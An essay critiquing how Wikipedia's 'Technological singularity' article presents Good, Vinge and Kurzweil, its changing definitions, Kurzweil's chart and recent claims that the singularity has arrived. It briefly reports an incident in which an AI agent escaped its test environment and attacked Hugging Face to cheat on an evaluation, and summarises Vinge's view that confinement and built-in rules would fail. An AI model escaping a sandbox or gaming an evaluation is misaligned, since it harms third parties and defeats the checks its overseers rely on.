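# Wikipedia's "Technological singularity" article and how it frames the debate

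## What the article says about Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, usually through machines smarter than people, escapes human control or prediction. Most of the central ideas in Wikipedia's article on it come from the statistician I. J. Good, the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The three describe rather different events, which the article presents under one name.

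In early December 2026 the article was long, with about 140 numbered references. It opens by defining the singularity as "a hypothetical event in which technological growth accelerates beyond human control", summarises Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and names people who doubt it. It then gives a history from the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century to the founding of Singularity University in 2009. The next parts cover superintelligence (an intelligence far beyond that of the most gifted humans), a list of predicted dates, and two kinds of possible route to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, and the amplification of human brains by drugs, genetic engineering, brain–computer interfaces or uploading. Later parts cover criticism, economic effects, the risk of human extinction and the dispute over a fast or slow takeoff. The passages on immortality and on what Barack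 Obama told *Wired* in 2016 are rather loosely connected to these topics.

Volunteers write the article, and anyone, registered or not, may edit it unless administrators have protected it. Wikipedia's neutral point of view rule requires editors to represent the significant published views fairly, in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, and to describe disputes without taking sides. Its no original research rule confines them to what published sources already contain, so they may not add their own theories or combine claims from different sources to imply a conclusion that none of them states. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil contradict one another in places, but an editor who notices a contradiction may not point it out until a published author has.

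### Good's argument

Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), needed only three sentences for the argument, and the article quotes them in full. In steps, they run as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
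3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Gizmodo has called this passage "a simple and elegant proof", though "proof" seems too strong. Step 3 is reasonable enough, since a better designer than people ought to be able to improve on a machine that people built, unless that machine is already near some ceiling. But step 4 requires the improvements to keep coming, and Good gives no reason why each generation should be easy for the previous one to design. The article reports a 2017 survey of machine-learning researchers in which 29% thought the intelligence explosion argument was likely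 or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% put the chance at about even, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

Under the condition in step 5, people are supposed to learn from the machine how to control it, so the machine must already be docile before anyone knows how to make it so. Writers who quote Good sometimes leave this clause out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* ends the quotation at "need ever make", even though the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has long warned about such machines. The Wikipedia article includes the clause in its history section but not in its opening summary.

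That summary also changes the mechanism. It describes an "upgradable intelligent agent" that improves itself in cycles, whereas the machines in Good's three sentences design other machines. Good mentioned self-improvement only as an aside. He recalled a science-fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job, and replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

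Good's paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." The article leaves this out, and a reader who knows only its quotation from Good will probably think he was issuing a warning. The article also leaves out his attempt to estimate the machine's value. He started from an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested a million times that sum, "although the sign is uncertain", since the human race might also become redundant.

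The article also omits a step that the argument needs. Good's definition starts with a machine already far above every human being, without explaining how engineers would build one. He addressed this in a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence when it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good answered that if a machine of ordinary intelligence were possible, it was "fairly probable" that it could be made ultraintelligent "at double the cost". This is a much weaker claim than "unquestionably", and he offered no calculation for the figure.

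The date 1965 is a little late, too. Muehlhauser (2012) traces the idea to a 1959 text in which Good wrote that a good enough machine could be put to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur.

### When improvements run away

Good's missing premise appears elsewhere in the article, as the condition that each improvement should generate at least one more, on average, for movement toward a singularity to continue. This works like a chain reaction. If each improvement leads to 0.8 further ones, the first brings 0.8, those bring 0.64, then 0.512, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.8), or five improvements including the first. At 0.9 the total is ten and at 0.99 it is a hundred, so a chain just short of the threshold can still produce many improvements before it ends. At exactly 1 the chain need not end, but it does not grow. At 1.2, the tenth round after the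 first improvement brings about six improvements and the twentieth about 38.

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky set a slightly stricter condition, that each improvement lead on average to more than one further improvement "of similar magnitude". The article's version doesn't account for the size of the improvements, which affects the total gain. If every improvement led to exactly one more, but each was half the size of the last, the chain would go on for ever and the total gain would never exceed twice the first step.

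The condition also leaves the length of each round unspecified. Whether "singularity" is a metaphor or a piece of mathematics depends on how long the rounds take. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. In the article's example, the per-person capacity of the world's general-purpose computers doubled every 18 months between 1986 and 2007. That makes 14 doublings in 21 years, or growth of about 16,000 times, but continuing the curve only ever gives larger finite numbers. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

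The version of May 2024 explained this with an example from Yudkowsky. Once AIs do the research that makes them faster, their speed doubles after 2 years, then after 1 year, then 6 months, 3 months and so on. The reason is simple: if a doubling takes two years of work at the original speed, researchers who think twice as fast need only one. The intervals add up as

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

At the end of each interval, the speed is 4/(4 − t) times the original, where t is the number of years since the start. The speed has doubled after two years, and it is 4 times the original after three years and 8 times after three and a half. At four years the formula divides by zero. No real computer would become infinitely fast, so the assumptions must fail before the fourth year ends. The 2024 text allowed for physical limits.

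The current version no longer includes the example or two similar passages. One applied the same reasoning to Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), and the other was about the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who described an "infinity point" of this kind in 1985. The word "hyperbolic" still appears twice, explained only by a link. Removing the example seems a real loss, because it showed readers the one sense in which the term "singularity" is literal.

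The closest remaining passage is about the economist Robin Hanson. The world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years in the agricultural era, and has doubled every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Growth was roughly exponential within each era, but the doubling time fell sharply between eras, most recently by a factor of 60. Another fall of that size would reduce it from 15 years to three months, which matches Hanson's suggestion that superhuman intelligence might make the economy double at least quarterly.

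### Vinge's opaque wall

Good was mostly interested in how to build the machine. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay first presented at a NASA symposium, is more concerned with what people could know about the world afterwards. Vinge attributed the Singularity to the creation of "entities with greater-than-human intelligence", which he thought might come about in four ways: computers that "wake up", networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity" and thought that without it people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

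Vinge drew on evolution to argue that the future would become unpredictable. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can simulate possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would differ from us as radically as we differ from the lower animals, and our old models of the world would stop working. Science-fiction writers were the first to feel this, he said, as "an opaque wall across the future".

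The article keeps Vinge's main argument that a self-upgrading superintelligence would end the human era, and that technological upheaval without superintelligence would not be a true singularity. It reduces his four routes to two categories, AI and intelligence amplification, and omits his opinion that amplification was probably the much easier route.

The article leaves out Vinge's doubts. He conceded that "maybe it won't happen at all" and described what failure would look like. If single neurons compute far more than most people believed, the hardware of 1992 might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and nothing would ever wake up. Popularisers of an idea rarely say so plainly what would count against it, and an article that gives critics so much room could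 have used the passage.

Vinge also disagreed with Good. He quoted the same passage, including the condition that the machine be docile, and objected that people could no more keep such a machine as their tool than rabbits or chimpanzees could keep a human as theirs. He thought confinement impractical because a machine that thinks a million times faster than the people confining it would find a way out. He also doubted built-in rules, because any strict enough to work would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. The article includes Good's condition and summarises Vinge's essay a few paragraphs later, but doesn't indicate that Vinge attacks the condition there. Wikipedia's ban on original research does not explain the omission, because Vinge made the connection himself.

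In May 2024, the article grouped the mathematician John von Neumann with Vinge and Kurzweil as people who defined the singularity through superintelligence. This contradicts Vinge's essay, in which he wrote that von Neumann had used the word but seemed to be "thinking of normal progress". The article has since improved by replacing von Neumann's name with Good's.

### Kurzweil's gradual ascent

Kurzweil starts from normal progress. His law of accelerating returns extends Moore's law to technology in general, and even to biological evolution. Under this law, the speed of change grows exponentially, and whenever one technology nears its limits, another takes over. This kind of acceleration needs no trigger. The article contrasts Kurzweil's gradual ascent with Vinge's rapidly self-improving intelligence, though it also quotes Kurzweil's phrase about a "rupture in the fabric of human history",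 which does not sound gradual.

An exponential curve has no special point, so Kurzweil had to choose one to call the singularity. How he chose is clear only from a footnote quoting his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He expected that in the early 2030s the computing power produced each year would roughly match the capacity of all living human brains, which he put at 10²⁶ calculations per second or somewhat more. He placed the singularity later, in the mid-2040s, when he expected a thousand dollars to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and the world to spend about 10¹² dollars a year on such machines. That spending would buy about 10³⁵ calculations per second, roughly a billion times his estimate for all living human brains.

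The body of the article describes this as the moment when computer intelligences "significantly exceed the sum total of human brainpower". That wording omits the factor of a billion, which amounts to about thirty doublings. A reader could easily think Kurzweil meant a point not far beyond parity, a level he expressly refused to count. The factor is also a matter of judgement, since a million or a trillion would have given a different date without changing the theory.

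### Yudkowsky's objection

The article reports that one author, Yudkowsky, thought these ideas had become confused. His 2007 post divides talk of the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so one can predict with fair precision when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
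| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will be different in kind | Nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still, which closes a feedback loop | The loop runs away and produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

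Yudkowsky's test case is a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like. The forecaster contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim by trying to outguess a superhuman mind. He also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, on which progress would leave the old curve and run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. Yudkowsky did not work through the conflict between Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion. These two are also in some tension, since anyone who expects a rapid surge to superintelligence is already predicting something about the period Vinge considers unpredictable.

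According to the article, Yudkowsky suggested that the various definitions of the singularity are "mutually incompatible rather than mutually reinforcing". The article correctly describes his example, Kurzweil's extrapolation. But Yudkowsky wrote that the three core claims support each other, and that only the strong claims tend to conflict. Leaving out this mutual support is hard to reconcile with Wikipedia's requirement that a summary reflect its source's conclusions. On Yudkowsky's account, a reader can consistently believe that change is speeding up, that smarter minds would make the future very strange, and that such minds would go on to improve themselves. The conflict arises if the reader also accepts Kurzweil's precise forecasts for the period that Vinge considered unpredictable.

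## How the opening definition changed and where it spread

The article has to begin with one definition, even though Good, Vinge and Kurzweil disagreed. Editors have repeatedly rewritten this definition since 2001. It appears in the lead, the opening paragraphs that also summarise the rest of the article. Some versions treat superintelligence as the singularity itself, others as its cause or its outcome. In 2013, editors wrote that people would lose the ability to predict events, and in recent years they have added that people would also lose control over them.

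### The early page and the dispute of 2006

In early 2001 the page described progress accelerating "essentially to infinity". Taken literally, this requires hyperbolic growth, but "essentially" also allows a looser reading in which progress becomes too fast for anyone to follow. The page included comments by Jimmy Wales, one of Wikipedia's founders, next to the definition. Editors now keep such comments on a separate talk page, where they discuss changes to the article.

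Description and opinion often ran together on Wikipedia in those weeks. Reagle (2010), in *Wikipedia 10K redux*, quotes the first article on altruism, which included the claim that altruism "doesn't really exist" and cited Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. The earliest pages had not survived upgrades to the site's software, but in 2010 the developer Tim Starling opened an old file and found complete backups from February, March and August 2001. The backups held series of changes instead of finished pages, so Reagle wrote a script that applied the changes in order and rebuilt the first 10,000 contributions, which covered about six weeks. Some changes would not apply and he could not resolve some text encodings, so the reconstructed wording may be slightly off in places.

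By 2006 two editors, Schaefer and Beowulf314159, were arguing over whether the article should allow a broader meaning of the word. Schaefer later complained that the article joined two "completely incompatible meanings". The complaint has some merit, because the Industrial Revolution was a singularity if any sharp acceleration counts, but not if a singularity requires minds greater than human ones. In the January 2013 version, the lead required superintelligence, while the history section reported that Robin Hanson counted the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions as past singularities.

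Since at least 2013 the article has dealt with the problem by giving both views. Some writers apply the word to any radical social change caused by new technology such as molecular nanotechnology, while Vinge and others reply that without superintelligence this would not be a true singularity. By about 2018 these views had their own heading, "Non-AI singularity". The heading was gone by December 2026, but both views remained. Giving both seems fair in the body of the article, but the article's opening sentence has to commit to one meaning.

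### Where superintelligence comes in

Four versions of the lead place superintelligence in three different ways, since the two most recent agree.

| Version | What the singularity is | Place of superintelligence | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | An occurrence | It is the singularity | Prediction |
| About 2018 | A hypothesis | Trigger in the first sentence, result in the second | Understanding |
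| May 2024 | A future point in time | Result, in the most popular version of the hypothesis | Control and prediction |
| December 2026 | An event | Result, in the most popular version of the hypothesis | Control and prediction |

In January 2013 the article defined the singularity as "the theoretical emergence of superintelligence through technological means". Under this definition, the emergence of superintelligence is the singularity, so it makes no sense to ask whether one would cause the other. The definition also doesn't require acceleration, since a single superintelligent machine would be enough even if it never improved itself or built another. The article then added, as a consequence, that people could not foresee events after the arrival of such an intelligence because they would struggle to comprehend it.

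In the next paragraph of that lead, the editors wrote that "proponents" typically expect an intelligence explosion, in which superintelligences design ever more powerful minds until the results greatly surpass any human. This description is confused, because a superintelligence by definition already greatly surpasses any human.

A copy from about 2018 makes superintelligence the cause, now defining the singularity as "the hypothesis that" the invention of artificial superintelligence "will abruptly trigger runaway technological growth". "Hypothesis" was presumably meant to signal doubt, but a hypothesis is not an event and cannot take place in a given year, yet the same copy reports Kurzweil's belief that the singularity "will occur by approximately 2045". The later wording, "hypothetical event", expresses the same doubt without this mistake.

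The 2018 lead had two further problems. Its first sentence said superintelligence would set off runaway growth, but its second described an upgradable agent, such as a computer running artificial general intelligence, that improves itself until it becomes a powerful superintelligence, so superintelligence was also the result. The two sentences could be consistent if a modest superintelligence started the process and a far greater one emerged at the end, but the lead did not suggest this. The word "artificial" also excluded people with enhanced brains, whom Vinge had included. Yet the article still listed brain enhancement among the paths to an intelligence explosion, and argued that having several paths made a singularity more likely.

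By May 2024 the first sentence no longer mentioned superintelligence and instead described a future point at which technological growth "becomes uncontrollable and irreversible", with unforeseeable consequences. The December 2026 version no longer mentions irreversibility but still describes a loss of control. In both versions, the second sentence introduces superintelligence as the end result of Good's intelligence explosion, which the article calls the most popular version of the hypothesis. The first sentence now fits the broad meaning that editors were disputing in 2006, while the second fits the narrow one.

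Putting control into the definition changes which futures count as a singularity. If engineers build a superintelligence that obeys them and makes discoveries nobody could have foreseen, that is a singularity under the 2013 definition, but not under the current one if people can still slow or direct the growth that follows. Good hoped for something very like this from his docile machine, so his best outcome falls outside the article's first sentence, even though the second sentence presents his model as the leading version of the idea. Runaway nanotechnology without superintelligence fails the 2013 definition but could meet the current one.

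Editors changed how certain the second sentence is, too. In the version from about 2018, the self-improving agent "would" enter its cycle. The wording is "will eventually" in the May 2024 version and "could eventually" in the December 2026 version. The last is the most defensible, since the condition for a runaway chain may not hold. Editors also rewrote a sentence in the body. In earlier versions, leading writers define the singularity in terms of the creation of superintelligence, while in the current version that creation is the "trigger". The body therefore presents superintelligence as the start of the singularity, while the lead presents it as the culmination of the process.

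### The merger with "Intelligence explosion"

Wikipedia had a separate page on the intelligence explosion until August 2018, when editors merged it into the article on the singularity. The copy from about 2018 comes from the old page's address, which fits the merger. Its text also looks merged, because it describes twice, in nearly identical words, how machines design ever better machines until physical limits stop them. The versions from January 2013 and May 2024 each have only one such passage.

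The one difference between the two passages in the 2018 copy is that the rounds of improvement "could accelerate" in the background section but "accelerate" in the section on Good. The second claim is firmer, and it appears as part of what the article calls Good's scenario.

Some of the changes in these years were improvements. In January 2013 the article's quotation from Good lacked the condition that the machine be docile, and by about 2018 editors had restored it. The merger has a drawback, though, because readers who look up the intelligence explosion now find it presented as one version of the singularity. Good's argument is about what machines could do to machine design. A person can accept it and still think "singularity" is a poor name for the result, or reject it and still expect technology to transform society.

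### Did von Neumann coin the word?

The January 2013 lead stated that John von Neumann had coined "singularity" to describe accelerating technology with an unpredictable outcome. The body credited Vinge with coining the longer term "technological singularity", and the history section said he was apparently the first to tie "singularity" specifically to intelligent machines. All three claims could be true, but reconciling them takes careful reading. A footnote added that Vinge's 1983 article in *Omni* did not contain the full phrase "technological singularity", which he used in a 1988 story collection.

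The evidence that von Neumann used the word "singularity" is a sentence by his fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, in a tribute published in 1958. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. The 2013 lead quoted these words as von Neumann's own. But Ulam was summarising what the conversation had "centered on", so the word may have been Ulam's.

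Schaefer argued that "singularity" in Ulam's report is an ordinary word, and this seems largely right. Mathematicians already used "essential singularity" for a point near which a function behaves extremely irregularly, so Ulam or von Neumann could have borrowed the term as a figure of speech. The word "some" also suggests a comparison more than a name. Still, the sentence applies the term to technology and to a break in human history, which makes it a forerunner of the later usage. It contains nothing about machines smarter than people, and Vinge thought von Neumann had normal progress in mind.

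Editors have gradually weakened the claim. By about 2018 the article credited von Neumann with the first use of the "concept", and by December 2026 it called him "the first person known to have discussed" a singularity in technological progress. "Known" sensibly allows for earlier uses that nobody has found, although the sentence still attributes the word "singularity" to von Neumann rather than Ulam. In the versions of about 2018 and May 2024, a later section called the same remark only "one of the first uses of the term", so the article was inconsistent for years.

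The article gained a new claim about von Neumann while another became more cautious. In January 2013, it did not yet list him with Vinge and Kurzweil as someone who defined the singularity in terms of superintelligence. Someone had added his name by about 2018, although Ulam's sentence does not support this.

### Vinge's black hole

The 2013 version also credited Vinge with the analogy that prediction would break down after superintelligence as physics breaks down at the singularity "beyond the event horizon of a black hole". Its history section quoted his 1983 description of the transition as "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He did not mention an event horizon there, and commenters on a draft FAQ noticed the error. The footnote for the analogy linked to a page by the Singularity Institute, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was then called,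 rather than to anything by Vinge.

An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole. No light or other signal can escape from inside it, so people outside cannot see past it, but the equations of physics still work there. At the centre, those equations stop giving usable answers. As a metaphor, the horizon stands for missing information and the centre for theories that no longer apply.

Vinge's writing gives some support to each. His 1993 essay describes both an opaque wall across the future and models of the world that stop working. In 1988 he wrote of having "fallen into a technological 'black hole'", which would involve crossing its event horizon. The article therefore got his 1983 wording wrong but was fairly close to his thinking. Yudkowsky named Vinge's school "Event Horizon", which probably makes the mistake easier to make.

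By May 2024 the lead quoted Vinge's phrase about knotted space-time directly. The quotation is accurate, but the paraphrase around it is rather weak. It changes Vinge's "intellectual transition" to a "technological and social" one and replaces "impenetrable", the whole point of his comparison, with "similar in some sense". The December 2026 version has the same wording in its history section.

### Evidence of influence

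Schaefer, an editor who had argued over the article's text, summed up the case for its influence as "Life imitates Wikipedia". This impression is a reason to look for influence, but it isn't much evidence of it.

Better evidence comes from July 2006, when the technology news site Slashdot quoted the lead on its front page, where people who had not gone to Wikipedia for it read the editors' wording. Bloggers, forums and reference sites have also reused the text. The copy of about 2018 is on a server of the Budapest University of Technology and Economics. Another copy, in the University of North Texas's web archive, contains both the von Neumann and event-horizon claims. It is dated September 2014, but it nearly matches the text of January 2013 and its references stop around 2012, so it is probably an older text that somebody had kept online. If so, correcting the Wikipedia article does not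 correct what people read elsewhere.

All of this shows that the definition's wording spread. It is harder to show that the wording changed what anyone thought or wrote, because a blogger who quotes a definition may already have held the same view. A high search ranking or many page views would likewise show only how many people could have been influenced.

Neil Thompson and Douglas Hanley tested Wikipedia's influence with an experiment in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (2017). They commissioned new articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia lacked, published a randomly chosen half, and held back the rest. They then compared the language of later scientific papers on the two sets of topics and found that it had moved closer to that of the published articles. Because they chose which articles to publish at random, the difference is good evidence that Wikipedia can change what specialists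 write.

The singularity article has probably had some effect of this kind, particularly on newcomers, but no study appears to have measured it. The chemistry result can't be used to estimate the size of the effect, because the chemistry articles filled gaps in technical subjects, whereas the singularity already had well-known advocates and popular books. There is also no comparison group, because nobody withheld a similar article in 2001.

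The two misattributions are poor evidence that later authors drew on Wikipedia, because both could have reached them by other routes. The article cited the Singularity Institute's page for the event-horizon analogy, so later writers could have found it there. Kurzweil had cited von Neumann's use of "singularity" in a foreword to von Neumann's *The Computer and the Brain*, so that claim could have spread from the foreword. An error that began on Wikipedia would be better evidence, because authors who repeated it would very likely have taken it from there, directly or at second hand.

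## Kurzweil's chart, the predicted dates and the announcements of 2025 and 2026

The article has long discussed a chart by Kurzweil that seems to bear on when the singularity is supposed to happen. Each point on the chart is a milestone, from early events in evolution to modern inventions. The horizontal axis shows how long ago the milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows how long the next one took to arrive. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the time by the same factor. The points lie close to a straight line that runs down towards the present.

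### What the straight line means

Suppose that milestones happened 1,024, 512, 256 and 128 years ago. The gaps between them are 512, 256 and 128 years, so each gap is half of the time that then remained until today. If T is the number of years before the present, the gap is T/2, and

log(gap) = log T − log 2.

These milestones form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. If the pattern continues, there are further milestones 64, 32 and 16 years ago, and so on, with infinitely many before today. At T years before today, milestones arrive at a rate of roughly 2/T per year, which is one per 512 years at the start and one per 64 years by the fourth milestone. The formula divides by zero at T = 0, so the growth is hyperbolic.

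Under exponential growth, the gap would halve at regular intervals. Its logarithm would then fall by the same amount each year, which gives a straight line on a linear time axis but a curve on Kurzweil's axes. The table compares the example with an exponential trend that also starts at 512 years and halves every 256 years.

| Years before the present | Gap to the next milestone, hyperbolic | Gap to the next milestone, exponential |
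|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 512 | 512 |
| 512 | 256 | 128 |
| 256 | 128 | 64 |
| 128 | 64 | 45 |

The rows are equally spaced on the logarithmic time axis. The hyperbolic gap halves from each row to the next, while the exponential gap falls by a factor of 4, then 2, then about 1.4, and levels off at 32 years today.

In 2006 editors argued over the chart's caption, and one of them conceded that the plot fits an exponential trend. This conceded too much. The mistake is easy to make because a straight line does mean exponential growth on the more familiar kind of chart, where only the vertical axis is logarithmic, but both axes of Kurzweil's chart are logarithmic. The time remaining does shrink exponentially if one counts in milestones, since it halves with each one, but people who talk about exponential technology, Kurzweil included, are talking about years. The safest caption would have attributed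 the word "exponential" to him. The current article says only that the events fit a straight line on a log-log chart.

The chart therefore fits Kurzweil's theory rather badly. Taken at face value, it shows a stronger acceleration than he claimed. He thought progress was faster than exponential because successful technologies attract more investment, but even the "double" exponential growth he described stays finite at every date.

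### Objections to the chart

The writer Kevin Kelly argued that a chart of this kind always points to a singularity "now", whenever somebody draws it. The horizontal axis measures time back from the present, so the gaps can shrink to nothing only at the present. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Socio-technological Singularity* describes a chart that avoids this problem, in which Peter Peeters plotted the delay between a discovery and its practical use against the calendar year. His line reached zero in 2000. That date turned out to mean little, but his method could produce a date other than the day he drew the chart.

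Kelly's objection isn't quite right for a fixed list of events. If someone had drawn the example above at its last milestone, 128 years ago, the gaps would have been 57%, 67% and 100% of the remaining time instead of 50% each, and the line would have bent. But moving the present by 128 years makes no visible difference to an event a million years old, so most of Kurzweil's line would look just as straight from 1898. A chart-maker in 1898 would have filled in the recent end with inventions of the time. So the chart cannot support a date such as 2045, which Kurzweil derived separately from the price of computing power.

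The article also reports an objection that log-log charts are inherently biased towards straight lines. This seems fair for Kurzweil's chart. On an axis that runs from billions of years to decades, an error by a factor of two is barely visible, and the gap between one past milestone and the next can't be longer than the time from the first to the present.

The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked many of the milestones arbitrarily from early evolution. Kurzweil replied with a second chart, using 15 lists of events that other people had compiled, and these also fell near a straight line. The article says Kurzweil "rebutted" Myers with "neutral" sources, which gives him too much credit. The reply answers the suspicion that he chose events to suit his theory, but it doesn't address a bias that all the compilers may share.

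Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, has described such a bias. He found that notable events seem to crowd together towards a singularity this century, but warned that people may remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. Fifteen lists by modern authors would all share this bias. The reply also leaves Kelly's objection unanswered, since the second chart still measures time from the present.

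Theodore Modis, who studies growth curves, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected to Kurzweil's claim that exponential growth is nearly flat until it reaches a "knee" and then shoots up. An exponential curve has no knee, and the point where it seems to turn upwards depends on the scale of the plot. On a plot of ten doublings, the curve seems to turn around the eighth, but on a plot of twenty, the eighth looks flat and the turn seems to come around the eighteenth.

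Modis goes further and says that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential. He prefers the logistic curve, which looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. He argues that a quantity at the supposed knee of such a curve can grow only by another factor of about 100. That is fewer than seven doublings, whereas Kurzweil's 2045 date requires about thirty doublings beyond parity with all human brains.

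Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow curves of this shape, but he expects each to have a successor, as vacuum tubes had in transistors. He and Modis therefore disagree mainly about whether a successor will always arrive. American oil production, one of Modis's examples, became evidence against his view when it levelled off for decades and then passed its old peak as fracking opened up new supplies. However, one such recovery does not show that the same will always happen.

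In 2021 Modis tested the exponential trend more directly. He wrote that it implied five milestones in the previous 20 years on the scale of the transistor, DNA or the Internet, and that he could find none. This is a good kind of test, but it depends on judging the importance of milestones soon after they happen. A list compiled today would probably include modern AI, though that is still only one milestone.

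### What became of the forecasts

The article's list of predicted dates covers several different events, and only some of the forecasts are old enough to score.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, in the 20th century | Nobody built one |
| Moravec, 1988 | Enough computing power for human-level AI before 2010 | Unclear, since nobody knows how much is enough |
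| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Four years left |
| Moravec, 1998 | Human-level AI by 2040, and intelligence far beyond it by 2050 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045 | Open; he repeated both dates in 2024 |

The article gives two versions of computer scientist Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast. In the list of dates he predicts sufficient hardware, but in the history section he predicts "human-level intelligence in supercomputers by 2010", which clearly failed. Vinge's forecast is firmer in the list than in the history section, which correctly reports only that he would be surprised by a date before 2005 or after 2030.

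Vinge's and Kurzweil's predictions look more plausible now than they did a few years ago. Kahn (2026), in the *Fortune* article *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated papers on more than 370 open mathematical problems. In mathematics, machines may already have met Vinge's forecast, but both men had general intelligence in mind, and an outstanding mathematician can be ordinary at other things.

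The article also includes four informal polls of AI researchers from 2012 and 2013, now mostly of historical interest, in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040–2050. Its latest survey evidence is a September 2025 review of 15 years of surveys, in which most respondents expected artificial general intelligence by 2100. It adds that current surveys point to around 2040. Pooling 15 years of answers hides any recent change in opinion, and "by 2100" is a very weak prediction. Both items come from a single *Popular Mechanics* article, whose headline suggested that the singularity might arrive "Within the Next 3 Months". The researchers had forecast general intelligence, which the Wikipedia article places well below a singularity.

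### Claims that it has begun

In 2025 and 2026, editors added several people who think the singularity has arrived or is close. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gets the most space. In January 2025 he posted "near the singularity; unclear which side." He explained that this could refer to the idea that we live in a simulation, or to the impossibility of knowing when the critical moment of a takeoff occurs. The article calls the post "cryptic" and leaves out his explanation.

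Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* argues that the transformation will be gradual and that people will come to treat each new ability as routine. The Wikipedia article rightly cites the essay itself, but adds an unnecessary citation to a crypto news site. It also misquotes Altman's "the takeoff has started" as "the takeoff has commenced".

Altman made his plainest claim in July 2026, on the *Relentless* podcast: "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The Wikipedia article cites a third party's post on X for this. Its next sentence introduces Altman again, with his job title, and repeats that he thinks the singularity has arrived, this time citing ABC News. Editors could merge the two sentences and keep the better source. The first sentence usefully includes his remark that the transition is part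 of "one crazy exponential" without a decisive tipping point. This view is close to Kurzweil's gradual ascent and has the same difficulty, because if no point on the curve is special, it is hard to say what it means for "the moment" to have arrived.

The second sentence also credits Elon Musk with making the claim in July 2026. He wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X that month, in reply to a post about recent AI advances. One was an incident in which an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. But Kahn quotes Musk as saying "we have entered the singularity" in January. The different wordings suggest two statements, so both dates can be right. Musk apparently made the first statement half a year before Altman's podcast. Neither remark includes a definition of the singularity.

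The Hugging Face incident is weak evidence for a singularity as the article defines it, which is growth beyond human control. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, pointed out that the models were still working on a task people had given them and that OpenAI could shut them down.

The article's entry on Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, misquotes them as announcing in August 2026 that "as of January 1st [2026], the world had entered the singularity". That wording comes from Kahn. In its letter to investors, Stripe (2026) wrote that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity". Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which first reported the letter, quotes the last four words of that sentence, and TechSpot quotes it in full. The misquotation turns a working assumption that the company adopted into a factual claim about the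 world. It also shows that Wikipedia's editors took the line from Kahn, since anyone working from the letter would have copied different words.

There was also an announcement before August. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, the transcript of an onstage interview, Patrick Collison recalls opening the previous day by declaring it "day 119 of the singularity", which was 29 April if counted from 1 January.

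The letter used "singularity" to mean a large change in long-run trends, such as "a huge increase in the rate of new firm creation", and distanced itself from "millenarian forecasts". Stripe told Kahn that incorporations through its Atlas service had more than doubled and that new sign-ups had risen 50% in a year. These increases are striking, though Stripe has an interest in the story. Such growth requires neither superintelligence nor a loss of control, but it fits the broad meaning of "singularity" that editors were disputing in 2006.

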